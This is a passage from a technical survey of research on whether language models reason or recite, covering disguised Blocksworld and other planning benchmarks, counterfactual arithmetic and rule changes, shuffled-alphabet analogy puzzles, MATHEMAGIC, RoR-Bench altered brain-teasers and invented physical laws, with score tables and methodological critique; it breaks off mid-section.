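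Ordinary models scored near zero partly because they had so little help. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro was given 16 worked examples and solved 22.3% of the problems in a misleading version of Blocksworld. Its score rose to 37.8% when it also checked each action of its own plan and tried again if it found a mistake, for up to ten rounds.

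The same procedure raised Gemini's score on plain Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%, so the score gap grew from 27.5 to 51.5 points. On the disguised tasks, the model still solved only 37.3% when a validator told it whether each plan was right, so poor checking was not what held it back. It often failed to find a better plan after the validator rejected one.

### New tasks in eight domains

All of these tests used small tasks, and the plain and misleading sets had been public for some time. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were much larger than the earlier tasks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

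Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies
- Floortile: robots painting a pattern on floor tiles
- Miconic: a lift carrying passengers to their floors
- Rovers: planetary vehicles collecting samples and sending data
- Sokoban: pushing boxes to marked places in a grid
- Spanner: collecting spanners and using them to tighten nuts
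- Transport: vehicles delivering packages

Each model received the formal description of the domain and the task, examples from two other domains, and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt at each task and could not run programs. The validator VAL checked the plans. Corrêa and colleagues made the shifted versions by replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

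| Model | Solved with plain names | Solved with random names | Score gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 5.7% |

GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version. The best of three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and renaming does not affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with plain names and slightly fewer with random ones. Gemini also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds.

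These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan. Meaningful names still helped every model that could solve any of the problems, but the strongest model did almost as well without them. The test accepts any valid plan, however, so a model can succeed by following a safe routine. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works if the model keeps track of the blocks, though it can take many more moves than necessary.

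GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse in all eight domains under random names, so chance cannot explain their losses. Chance is harder to rule out for Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks. It solved fewer tasks in seven domains but improved from 30 to 34 in Transport, and other Gemini models also improved in some domains. The totals don't show how many individual tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back. If 50 tasks changed, a net loss of 14 would give p = 0.065 on McNemar's test. If only 22 changed, the smallest number consistent with the results for each domain, p would be about 0.004.

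Although the gap was small, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of the extra tokens were probably additional reasoning, but random strings also take more tokens to write. The model may have failed some of the disguised tasks only because it ran out of tokens.

### Recognising the puzzle behind the names

Random names do not hide a problem's structure, so a model may still recognise the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning gives some evidence of this. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules alone, for example by noticing that something was being pushed around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

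Such re-identification would let the model translate a familiar solution instead of reasoning from unfamiliar rules. Gemini lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised, falling from 104 to 97, and seven in the four it did not, falling from 141 to 134. If re-identification were the main reason for its success, it should have lost many more in the domains it did not recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability cannot be reduced to remembering domains.

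That conclusion seems right as far as it goes, since Gemini kept 95% of its successes in the domains it never named. It would be a mistake to infer that recognition made no difference in the others. Adding up the results of other models for the same two groups shows why:

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
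| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the first group and 17% in the second. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Disguising a domain apparently lowers performance more in the domains that Gemini recognised. Gemini may have avoided this drop because it recognised them or because it is better at working with arbitrary symbols, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

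The evidence from the second group is also limited. All four domains were public before Corrêa and colleagues wrote their tasks, and a model may use a familiar method without naming the puzzle it comes from. Childsnack and Spanner, which account for 84 of the 134 disguised tasks that Gemini solved in this group, have repetitive plans. Once a model works out the pattern, it can repeat it for each child or nut with little further search.

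A more direct test would keep the domain the same and vary only whether the model is told what it is. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with GPT-4. They told it that "province" means a block is clear, that "attack" means picking one up, and so on, and suggested planning in terms of blocks and translating the plan back at the end. Its score rose only to 10%, compared with about 35% on the plain tasks. So GPT-4 had trouble using the translation even when given one, whereas most of Gick and Holyoak's participants had simply failed to notice the similarity. The same comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro would show how much recognizing the domain contributes to its score.

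Recognizing the original problem can even lead a model to fail. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained specifically to write plans, which had never seen disguised Blocksworld during training. It got 0% of the disguised tasks right and tended to answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld. The researchers optimistically suggest that the model could connect the two versions. If so, it still didn't write its plans in the new vocabulary, as the tasks required.

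A model might also learn what an unfamiliar name means from how the rules use it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that solves 33% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The researchers examined the internal vectors that represent each action at different points in the model's written reasoning. As the reasoning went on, these vectors changed and became more consistent, whatever the action's original name. The researchers interpret this as the model building an abstract meaning for each action. The model could also be gradually replacing "attack" with "pick up", which would be another form of re-identification.

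### Replacing the names a few at a time

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) report a much larger effect than the one for Gemini. They took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless ones. The tasks and their shortest plans stayed the same.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
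| None | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| All | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The model, Qwen 2.5-72B, always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions as the share of new names grew. It lost 11 of its 27 successes, or 41%. This relative drop is almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's and about seven times Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

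With only 40 tasks, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the new ones, but these intervals ignore that both sets of names were tested on the same tasks. In a paired test, a net loss of 11 tasks would be significant unless at least 27 of the 40 results had changed, which would be a remarkable amount of instability. The small sample therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

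The choice of model is a better explanation for the difference from Gemini. Qwen 2.5-72B is an ordinary language model from 2024, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, including any working, while Gemini could use up to 65,536 for reasoning alone. If the new names made Qwen's working longer, more of its answers may have hit the limit. The difficulty of the tasks would lead us to expect the opposite result, since none of Qwen's needed more than ten steps and some of Gemini's needed hundreds.

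The scoring also failed a whole plan if the model wrote "stack" where the renamed version required a meaningless word. This rule is reasonable for a test of following instructions, but it treats a correct plan in the wrong vocabulary the same as a plan that could never work. Counting the two separately would show how many of the 11 losses were failures to translate back into the meaningless words.

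A second test in the same study makes the result look less stable. Debnath and colleagues used separate sets of 40 plain and 40 disguised tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the plain tasks and 35% of the disguised ones, while a smaller Qwen model fell from 40% to zero and Gemma2-9B from 40% to 27.5%. The sets contained different tasks, so this does not contradict the paired experiment. But Qwen 2.5-72B scored 67.5% on another collection of plain Blocksworld tasks, and the difference between its two plain scores is larger than the one caused by renaming. The researchers have no explanation for the pattern. They say they lacked the resources to test leading commercial models, and they make no claims about them.

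### Random names and misleading names

Random and misleading names can cause different mistakes, though testers often treat them as two versions of the same disguise. Random strings are awkward to copy and easy to confuse with one another, but they have no meaning to distract the model. A misleading word is easy to copy, but it has associations unrelated to its role in the problem. Someone who reads that an object must be in "harmony" before one can "attack" it may think about conflict instead of preconditions.

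The associations can even stop a model from answering. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave Mystery Blocksworld to Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, they got no plans because its safety filter rated the content as medium danger. The tasks were full of words like "attack", "pain" and "succumb". Counting these refusals as wrong answers would have created a large score gap unrelated to planning. Bohnet and colleagues got plans from the same model with their own misleading version of Blocksworld.

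Whether misleading or random names are harder seems to depend on the model and the task. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview scored 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random ones. The random version also had a new prompt format, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers had created the random version in case the misleading one was already in the training data, which would have raised the score on the misleading version.

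*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found the opposite order. Models had to work out the state of a game after several moves, in 35 games with formally stated rules. All the disguises lowered accuracy a little, but random strings lowered it less than dictionary words or numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2". The researchers suggest that dictionary words bring in irrelevant meanings and that the placeholders look too much alike. A tester who tried only the placeholders might therefore conclude that a model depends on meaningful names when it is actually confusing similar ones.

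Removing meaningful names sometimes helps. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), language models wrote programs to solve planning tasks instead of writing the plans themselves. One kind of program scores states to guide a search. With facts renamed to labels such as "p1", these programs solved at least three more tasks in three domains and did worse in two. The researchers call this surprising because earlier studies had found that renaming hurt performance. Part of the reason may be that a program needs each name only a few times, however long the plan it produces, while a model that writes out a 200-step plan has to get the names right in every step.

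## Familiar tasks with a changed rule or condition

A counterfactual version of a task keeps the familiar wording but changes one rule, unlike a disguised planning problem, which changes only the names. A model trained on the usual task will often have learned an answer that the new rule makes wrong.

### Addition in base 9 and ten other tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function,

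y = f_w(x),

where x is the input, y is the correct output and w is the set of assumptions under which the task takes place. In addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. People seldom state the base because it is nearly always 10, so almost all the sums in a model's training data have the same w. Ordinary tests vary x. Wu and colleagues vary w and state the new assumption in the question.

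Column addition follows the same rule in every base b. When a column's total reaches b, the solver subtracts b from it and carries 1. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, with no carrying, because neither 7 + 2 nor 2 + 6 reaches 10. In base 9, 7 + 2 reaches 9, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also reaches 9, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9², which is written as 100 in base 9.

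A model with a general method for addition only has to change the base b, but one that has just learned the answers to many base-10 sums will answer 89.

The 11 tasks, two of which involve programming, range from arithmetic to music. Each has a comprehension check:

| Task | Usual assumption | Changed assumption | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
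| Running programs; writing programs | Python numbers the items in a list from 0 | An invented language, ThonPy, numbers them from 1 | Pick an item from a short list |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Another order, such as verb first | Put a simple sentence back into English order |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that contradict it | Say which version of a premise is true |
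| Locating objects from compass directions | East is (1, 0) and north is (0, 1) | Swapped, rotated or shuffled axes | Give the coordinates of each direction |
| Writing code that draws an object | The object is upright | It is upside down or on its side | Add a line at the top of the picture |
| Placing guitar and ukulele chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string |
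| Naming the nth note of a famous tune | Its usual key | Another key | Name the nth note of the scale |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | The usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Give their starting squares |
| Completing a trio of cards in the game SET | The numbers of symbols are all equal or all different | Exactly two are equal | Judge a trio under both rules |

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and a version of PaLM 2. With or without the instruction "Let's think step by step," the models did substantially worse under the changed assumptions, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most scores were still better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so it generally understood the new rule but failed to apply it.

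Step-by-step prompting helped in most cases, but models still did worse when the rule or condition changed. With it, GPT-4 had the best score of any model on the ordinary compass task and also the largest drop when the axes changed. The prompting even made GPT-4 worse at placing chords on normally tuned instruments. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised fingerings it could not work out, so that spelling out the process caused errors.

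The drawings show that a model can interpret a rule correctly and still fail the task. GPT-4 put the extra line in the right place but drew the house and the penguin upright. Its transformed cake and unicorn were hard to recognise. GPT-3.5 often failed to produce valid programs for transformed objects. Only 62% to 75% of these were syntactically valid, compared with 99% of its programs for upright objects.

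### Why some changed rules are easier

All four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so text about them is fairly common. Bases 9 and 11 are rare, though they are closer to 10. Carrying cannot explain the difference between bases 8 and 9, because two random digits in base b produce a carry with probability (b − 1)/(2b), which is about 44% in both. The models did better in base 16 than in base 9 even though base 16 has six extra digits, usually written A to F.

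Other tasks had similar exceptions. Swapping north and south was usually the least harmful compass change, and PaLM 2 did better with the swap than without it. Several plotting libraries measure the vertical axis downwards, so the models may have seen many examples of a flipped axis. Among the guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, a popular alternative in which the lowest string is a tone lower. Changed rules therefore vary in how unfamiliar they are, and a tester who picks base 16 will measure a smaller gap than one who picks base 11.

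As sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, which Wu and colleagues took as another sign of memorisation. A slightly higher error rate per column in the other bases would also widen the gap as the sums got longer, which weakens this evidence. Providing up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap for two-digit sums, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the last few examples helped little.

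### Is the result obvious?

Wu and colleagues accept that these findings resemble the ordinary gap between performance on training data and on new data. A critic might call them trivial for that reason, since any trained system should do best on what it has seen most. But Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base, much as physicists use mathematics to predict what would happen in a very different universe.

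That standard is demanding, since most adults would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues respond that people are able to adapt, even if they need extra time, but they did not test this hypothesis. A changed rule can also add a step to the task. To find a note of a tune in a new key, many musicians first find it in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues reply that needing to start from the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting.

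Models that did well on the usual version of a task mostly did well on the changed version too, and the kinds of problem that were harder in one version were harder in the other. Some of the skill must therefore carry over, so the researchers do not conclude that the models only recite. They see reasoning and reciting as a continuum and think a model can do both on the same problem.

These tests used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) also tests addition in the same bases, with sums such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), reasoning models had trouble even with simple additions when the questions contained misleading verbal cues. OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. As the cues became more misleading, R1's chance of giving the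 right sum fell by half, and in the last condition it was below 50%. Unlike GPT-4o and V3, the reasoning models sometimes replied to the sentence in the question instead of adding. Apparently, long written reasoning can either help a model ignore a familiar association or give it more opportunity to follow one.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Changed rules also became central to a dispute about analogies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles in which, for example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m.

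In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. Some puzzles involved only a new set of letters. Others required the solver to generalise further, for instance to a reversed string or one with every letter doubled. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7 across types. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

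Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones. They wrote puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, which they included in the question. Its first 14 letters are:

> x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

Suppose that x y l k becomes x y l b. What does t n j r become? Only the last letter has changed, from k to b. In this alphabet, k is the fourth letter and b the sixth, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The new string ends in r, and the letter two places after r is a, so the answer is t n j a.

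Mistakes here can have different causes. Moving two places in the ordinary alphabet gives t n j t, and moving only one place in the shuffled alphabet gives t n j q. Replacing the last letter with b gives t n j b, which follows a rule that fits the example but is less abstract than the intended one. The researchers count all three answers as wrong.

On puzzles with both the shuffled alphabet and steps of two places, GPT-3 got less than 10% right for four of the six types of change. It did well only when it had to delete a repeated letter or put the given letters in order, neither of which requires a letter from outside the string. The 121 students who took the same test were about as accurate as they were on ordinary puzzles.

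To check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet at all, Hodel and West also tried puzzles with steps of one place. They counted this as a success if GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, which it did for every puzzle type except predecessor puzzles, in which the first letter moves back. This is a low bar, and the puzzles were a milder form of the main test rather than separate questions about the rule.

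Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a more gradual test, which they first described in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* and then expanded in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the larger study, they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. People's accuracy on the simplest puzzles stayed roughly constant, while the models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. On puzzles that required three further generalisations, people and models both did badly with every alphabet, and people got only 26.0% right.

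The study also included grids of digits with one blank to fill in. In the original grids, the blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions of a sample grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for GPT-4 or people. When the blank is at the end, a system that predicts the next word can answer by continuing the text, and moving the blank removes this advantage.

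### Counting or reasoning?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first study. They pointed out that they had designed many of their original problems from scratch, including the grids of digits. They also proposed that the failures could instead come from poor counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a model has to count along the list to find each letter's position, and language models are known to count badly.

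They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. GPT-4 did much worse than people on the shuffled alphabet when it couldn't run code, but about as well when it could (p = 0.50 for the difference from people). It usually wrote code to find the letters' positions without being told to. In 46% of its remaining mistakes, it followed a valid alternative rule, such as replacing the last letter with b, compared with 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's first study. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that in that first study, GPT-4 without code followed such rules in only 22% of its mistakes and GPT-3 in 5.81%.

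The two runs also differed in their prompts. The prompt for the run without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer. The prompt for the run with code did not, and GPT-4 typically reasoned at length before answering. Either the code or the written reasoning could have raised its score, and separating their effects would require a third run with reasoning but no code. GPT-4 also attempted only 120 problems with code, compared with 600 without, and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer.

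Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks also cast doubt on the counting explanation. The models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. Someone can solve the example above without knowing that r is the twelfth letter, by finding r in the list and reading on two places. But the solver also has to work out the step size from the first pair of strings, and these models had to do everything without writing out their working. They might be able to do each part separately and still fail to combine them.

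The results show that the early GPT models were unreliable when they had to answer such puzzles immediately. Webb and colleagues are right that this need not be a failure of analogy, but it does weaken their original claim, because that claim was about immediate answers to new problems, and people handled the new alphabet without code. Webb and colleagues published the final version of their reply in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025.

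Later studies examined models' internal workings as well as their scores. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, which saw one worked example, also became less accurate as more of the alphabet was shuffled. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) traced how models continue simple patterns. Early components convert words or letters into abstract variables based on the relations between them, middle components continue the pattern using those variables, and late components convert the result back into a word or letter. This supports Webb's side of the argument, since such a mechanism would not depend on which letters it receives.

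A mechanism of this kind may still work unreliably. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on letter strings in the normal alphabet. Given two examples, both models solved most puzzles in which the last letter moves forward. Moving the first letter back was harder. Gemma copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. These experiments did not use a shuffled alphabet. None of the tests that did included a reasoning model, so the dispute is mostly about how older systems behaved.

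### Arithmetic with new meanings

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, on a wider range of changed rules. Their program takes short calculations from the worked solutions in GSM8K, changes the meaning of a symbol, a number or the whole expression, and computes the new answer. A random seed determines the calculations and the details of each rule, so the program can produce a new test whenever an old one leaks. Here are the nine rules applied to 123 + 10, which is normally 133:

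| Rule | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plus means times | 123 × 10 | 1230 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2 | 213 + 20 = 233, then swap back | 133 |
| Reverse the digits | 321 + 1 = 322, then reverse | 223 |
| Rotate the digits one place | 312 + 1 = 313, then rotate | 331 |
| Add 5 to the result | 133 + 5 | 138 |
| Negate the result | −(133) | −133 |
| Take the remainder after dividing by 11 | 133 = 12 × 11 + 1 | 1 |
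| Replace the first number with cos 60° | 0.5 + 10 | 10.5 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 133 = 2 × 64 + 5 | 205 |

As the second row shows, the usual answer is sometimes still correct under the changed rule. This happened in about 20% of the questions, so a model that always ignores the new rule scores about 20%.

O'Brien and colleagues either told the models the rule or left them to infer it from examples. Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. Some of the results were:

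| Model | 8 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.4% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.1% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4% | 16.9% | 43.1% | 39.7% |

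Every model here except GPT-5 did better when given a one-sentence rule than when given 512 examples. The weaker models mainly had trouble finding the rule, while GPT-5 could often find it.

When Qwen2.5 72B was given examples but not the rule, it at first tended to give the ordinary answer. With more examples, it did this less often and more often tried to apply a new rule but got it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a shift from ignoring the rule to struggling with the procedure. Rotating digits was an exception. Rotation often leaves a number unchanged, as when a two-digit number is rotated two places, so the model could score well by giving the ordinary answer. Telling it the rule made it do worse, perhaps because it then expected every answer to change.

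Some of the mistakes may come from the wording. The hint for a change of base was "The numeral system was changed to base 8." A model could reasonably take this to mean that all the numbers in the question are in base 8, as in Wu and colleagues' task. Then 123 + 10 is still 133, but the answer key has 205, and the analysis would class 133 as a return to ordinary mathematics. The standard instructions also told models to answer in "decimal numbers only", which seems to conflict with an answer in base 8. O'Brien and colleagues attribute Qwen's difficulty with this rule to its complexity, but the ambiguity could be just as important. It would help explain why examples cut GPT-5's errors from 16.3% to 3.6% even when it already had the rule.

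### Training on changed arithmetic

Extra training in ordinary mathematics did not help models infer new rules. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the mathematics version scored 20.4%, no better than if it had ignored the rule. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that specialising in mathematics harmed the model's general reasoning. The evidence for such a broad claim is limited, because only this pair of models showed the difference. The two smaller models they compared both stayed near 20%.

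They also trained Qwen2.5 7B on the changed arithmetic, using 2,500 sets of eight examples for each rule. After training on all nine rules, accuracy on the training questions rose most for the cosine rule, by 60.6 points. On new questions, most gains were much smaller, and accuracy fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits and 14.3 points for rotated digits. Only negation improved more on the new questions (55.1 points) than on the training questions (46.8 points).

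When O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on one rule, it got worse at the others. When they trained it on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, it improved by 31.3 points on negation and by only 0.4 on taking remainders, and got worse by 25.5 on swapping digits. They conclude that the model memorised surface patterns and did not learn how to infer rules.

The design of the training data may have encouraged this. All of it came from a single random seed, which also sets details such as the constant to add or the base to use. If those details varied little, the model could memorise them instead of inferring them from the examples. Negation has no such detail to memorise, which may be why it transferred so well. Training on many seeds would show whether the model can learn the general skill when memorising the details no longer works.

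### Famous puzzles with one condition altered

In most of these tasks, the question states that a rule has changed. Changing one condition of a famous puzzle without pointing it out is a harder test for a model that relies on familiar wording. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, the wolf might eat cabbage and ignore the goat. A model that recites the usual solution would take the goat across first, leaving the wolf to eat the cabbage. The change can also remove the difficulty. If the boat can hold the farmer and all three items, he needs only one crossing.

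This reverses the logic of a disguised puzzle, where the wording changes and the solution does not. The two tests detect different habits:

| How the model answers | Disguised puzzle | Altered puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the stated conditions | Right | Right |
| Relies on familiar wording | Wrong, because the wording is gone | Wrong, usually with the old answer |
| Recognises the original and adapts its solution | Right | Wrong if it overlooks the alteration |

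The last row shows why both tests are needed. A model that maps the osk to the wolf can pass the disguised test by solving the familiar puzzle. On the altered test, matching the question to the familiar puzzle leads to the wrong answer unless the model also checks whether every condition still holds. This mistake matters outside puzzles too, for example if a model applies standard advice to a case where one unusual fact changes the right answer.

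### RoR-Bench

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench, a test of this kind in Chinese. Seventeen people collected brain-teasers and children's puzzles from the internet, choosing ones that leading models could mostly solve. They then altered each puzzle, with instructions to make it require a completely different solution, allow only one reasonable answer, and change the wording as little as possible. Six moderators checked the pairs. The test has 158 pairs of text questions and 57 pairs of questions about images.

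In one original question, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Yan and colleagues add that o1 also fails this question in English, but their translation says only that the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other. The Chinese wording is clear, so this ambiguity does not affect the main results.

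GPT-4o marked the answers, and each model tried every question five times. These are some of the average scores on the text questions:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
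| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Yan and colleagues describe the loss for the best models as about 60%. The loss was 56 points for o1 (65% of its original score) and 64 points for R1 (74%). Reasoning did not help Claude with the altered questions, and o1 did only slightly better than GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model.

The models may have lost points because they treated the alterations as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to have meant, which would often be helpful in everyday use. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the questions were correct and should be taken literally. It raised o1's score by 11 points and R1's by less than 4, so assumed typing errors may explain a modest part of the loss for some models but not most of it. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original questions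 from 81.9% to 44.4%, and it often made models too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the question had not defined fairness.

One prompt told the model to read the altered puzzle literally and first showed it the original puzzle and its solution, which could help it notice the difference. This raised o1's score to 49.4% but R1's only to 29.0%. Another prompt showed five other altered puzzles with their solutions, to warn the model that the questions were unusual, and raised o1's score to 43.9% and R1's to 27.8%.

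The models did worst on the 32 altered text questions that have no solution, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. On these, o1 scored 13.8% and R1 3.1%. These questions make up a fifth of the set and don't alone explain the low overall scores, since the published scores imply that o1 solved about 34% of the other altered questions and R1 about 28%. The models could recognise some unsolvable questions, and GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1% to 58.1% when it was given the literal instruction and one example of such a question.

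The image questions show more clearly how recognizing a question can mislead a model. Many are altered versions of well-known optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered images or questions, and o1 fell from 90.2% to 18.6%. Amazon's Nova Pro scored much lower on the originals, at 60.4%, but fell only to 51.6%. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the source of an image, such as a famous illusion, than the Claude models, which usually did not. Naming the source helped the models answer the original questions but apparently led them to overlook the alterations.

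A few faulty questions could not explain a gap of more than 50 points. It is less clear what the gap measures, because the altered puzzles need different solutions and may not be as easy or as hard as the originals. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain-teasers often trick people as well, but they give no human scores. The test also measures only how many answers are right. Counting the wrong answers that match the original solution would show how often a model was reciting, and a comprehension question such as "In which direction does each car drive?" would show whether it had identified the change.

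All these scores are for models available by April 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the questions are now public, so a developer could train a model on altered puzzles, and that model might then give the altered answer to the original question. Testers should therefore write new alterations and mix them with unaltered puzzles, so that a model can't succeed by always giving the familiar answer or by always avoiding it.

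## Invented physical laws and what-if worlds

Wu and colleagues told the model which rule had changed and tested whether it could apply the new one. In most tests with invented physics, the model isn't told the changed rule and has to work it out from observations that conflict with what it learned in training. It can therefore go wrong before it applies any rule.

Suppose that in some invented world the attraction between two bodies falls with distance to the power 1.5, whereas real gravity falls with the square of distance. The model may put the bodies at any distance and read off the force. At distance 1, it measures 8 units. Here are three laws that all fit this measurement, with the force each one predicts further out:

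| Distance | Power 1.5: 8/r^1.5 | Inverse-square: 8/r² | Screened: 8 × 2^(−(r − 1)/3)/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

A measurement at distance 4 rules out the inverse-square law, whatever its constant, because an inverse-square force must fall to a sixteenth of its strength between distances 1 and 4, and this one fell to an eighth. If the force follows some other power law, solving 4ⁿ = 8 gives an exponent of 1.5. But the screened force, which has an extra factor that makes it die away at long range, fits the same two measurements. Only the measurement at distance 16 rules out the screened force.

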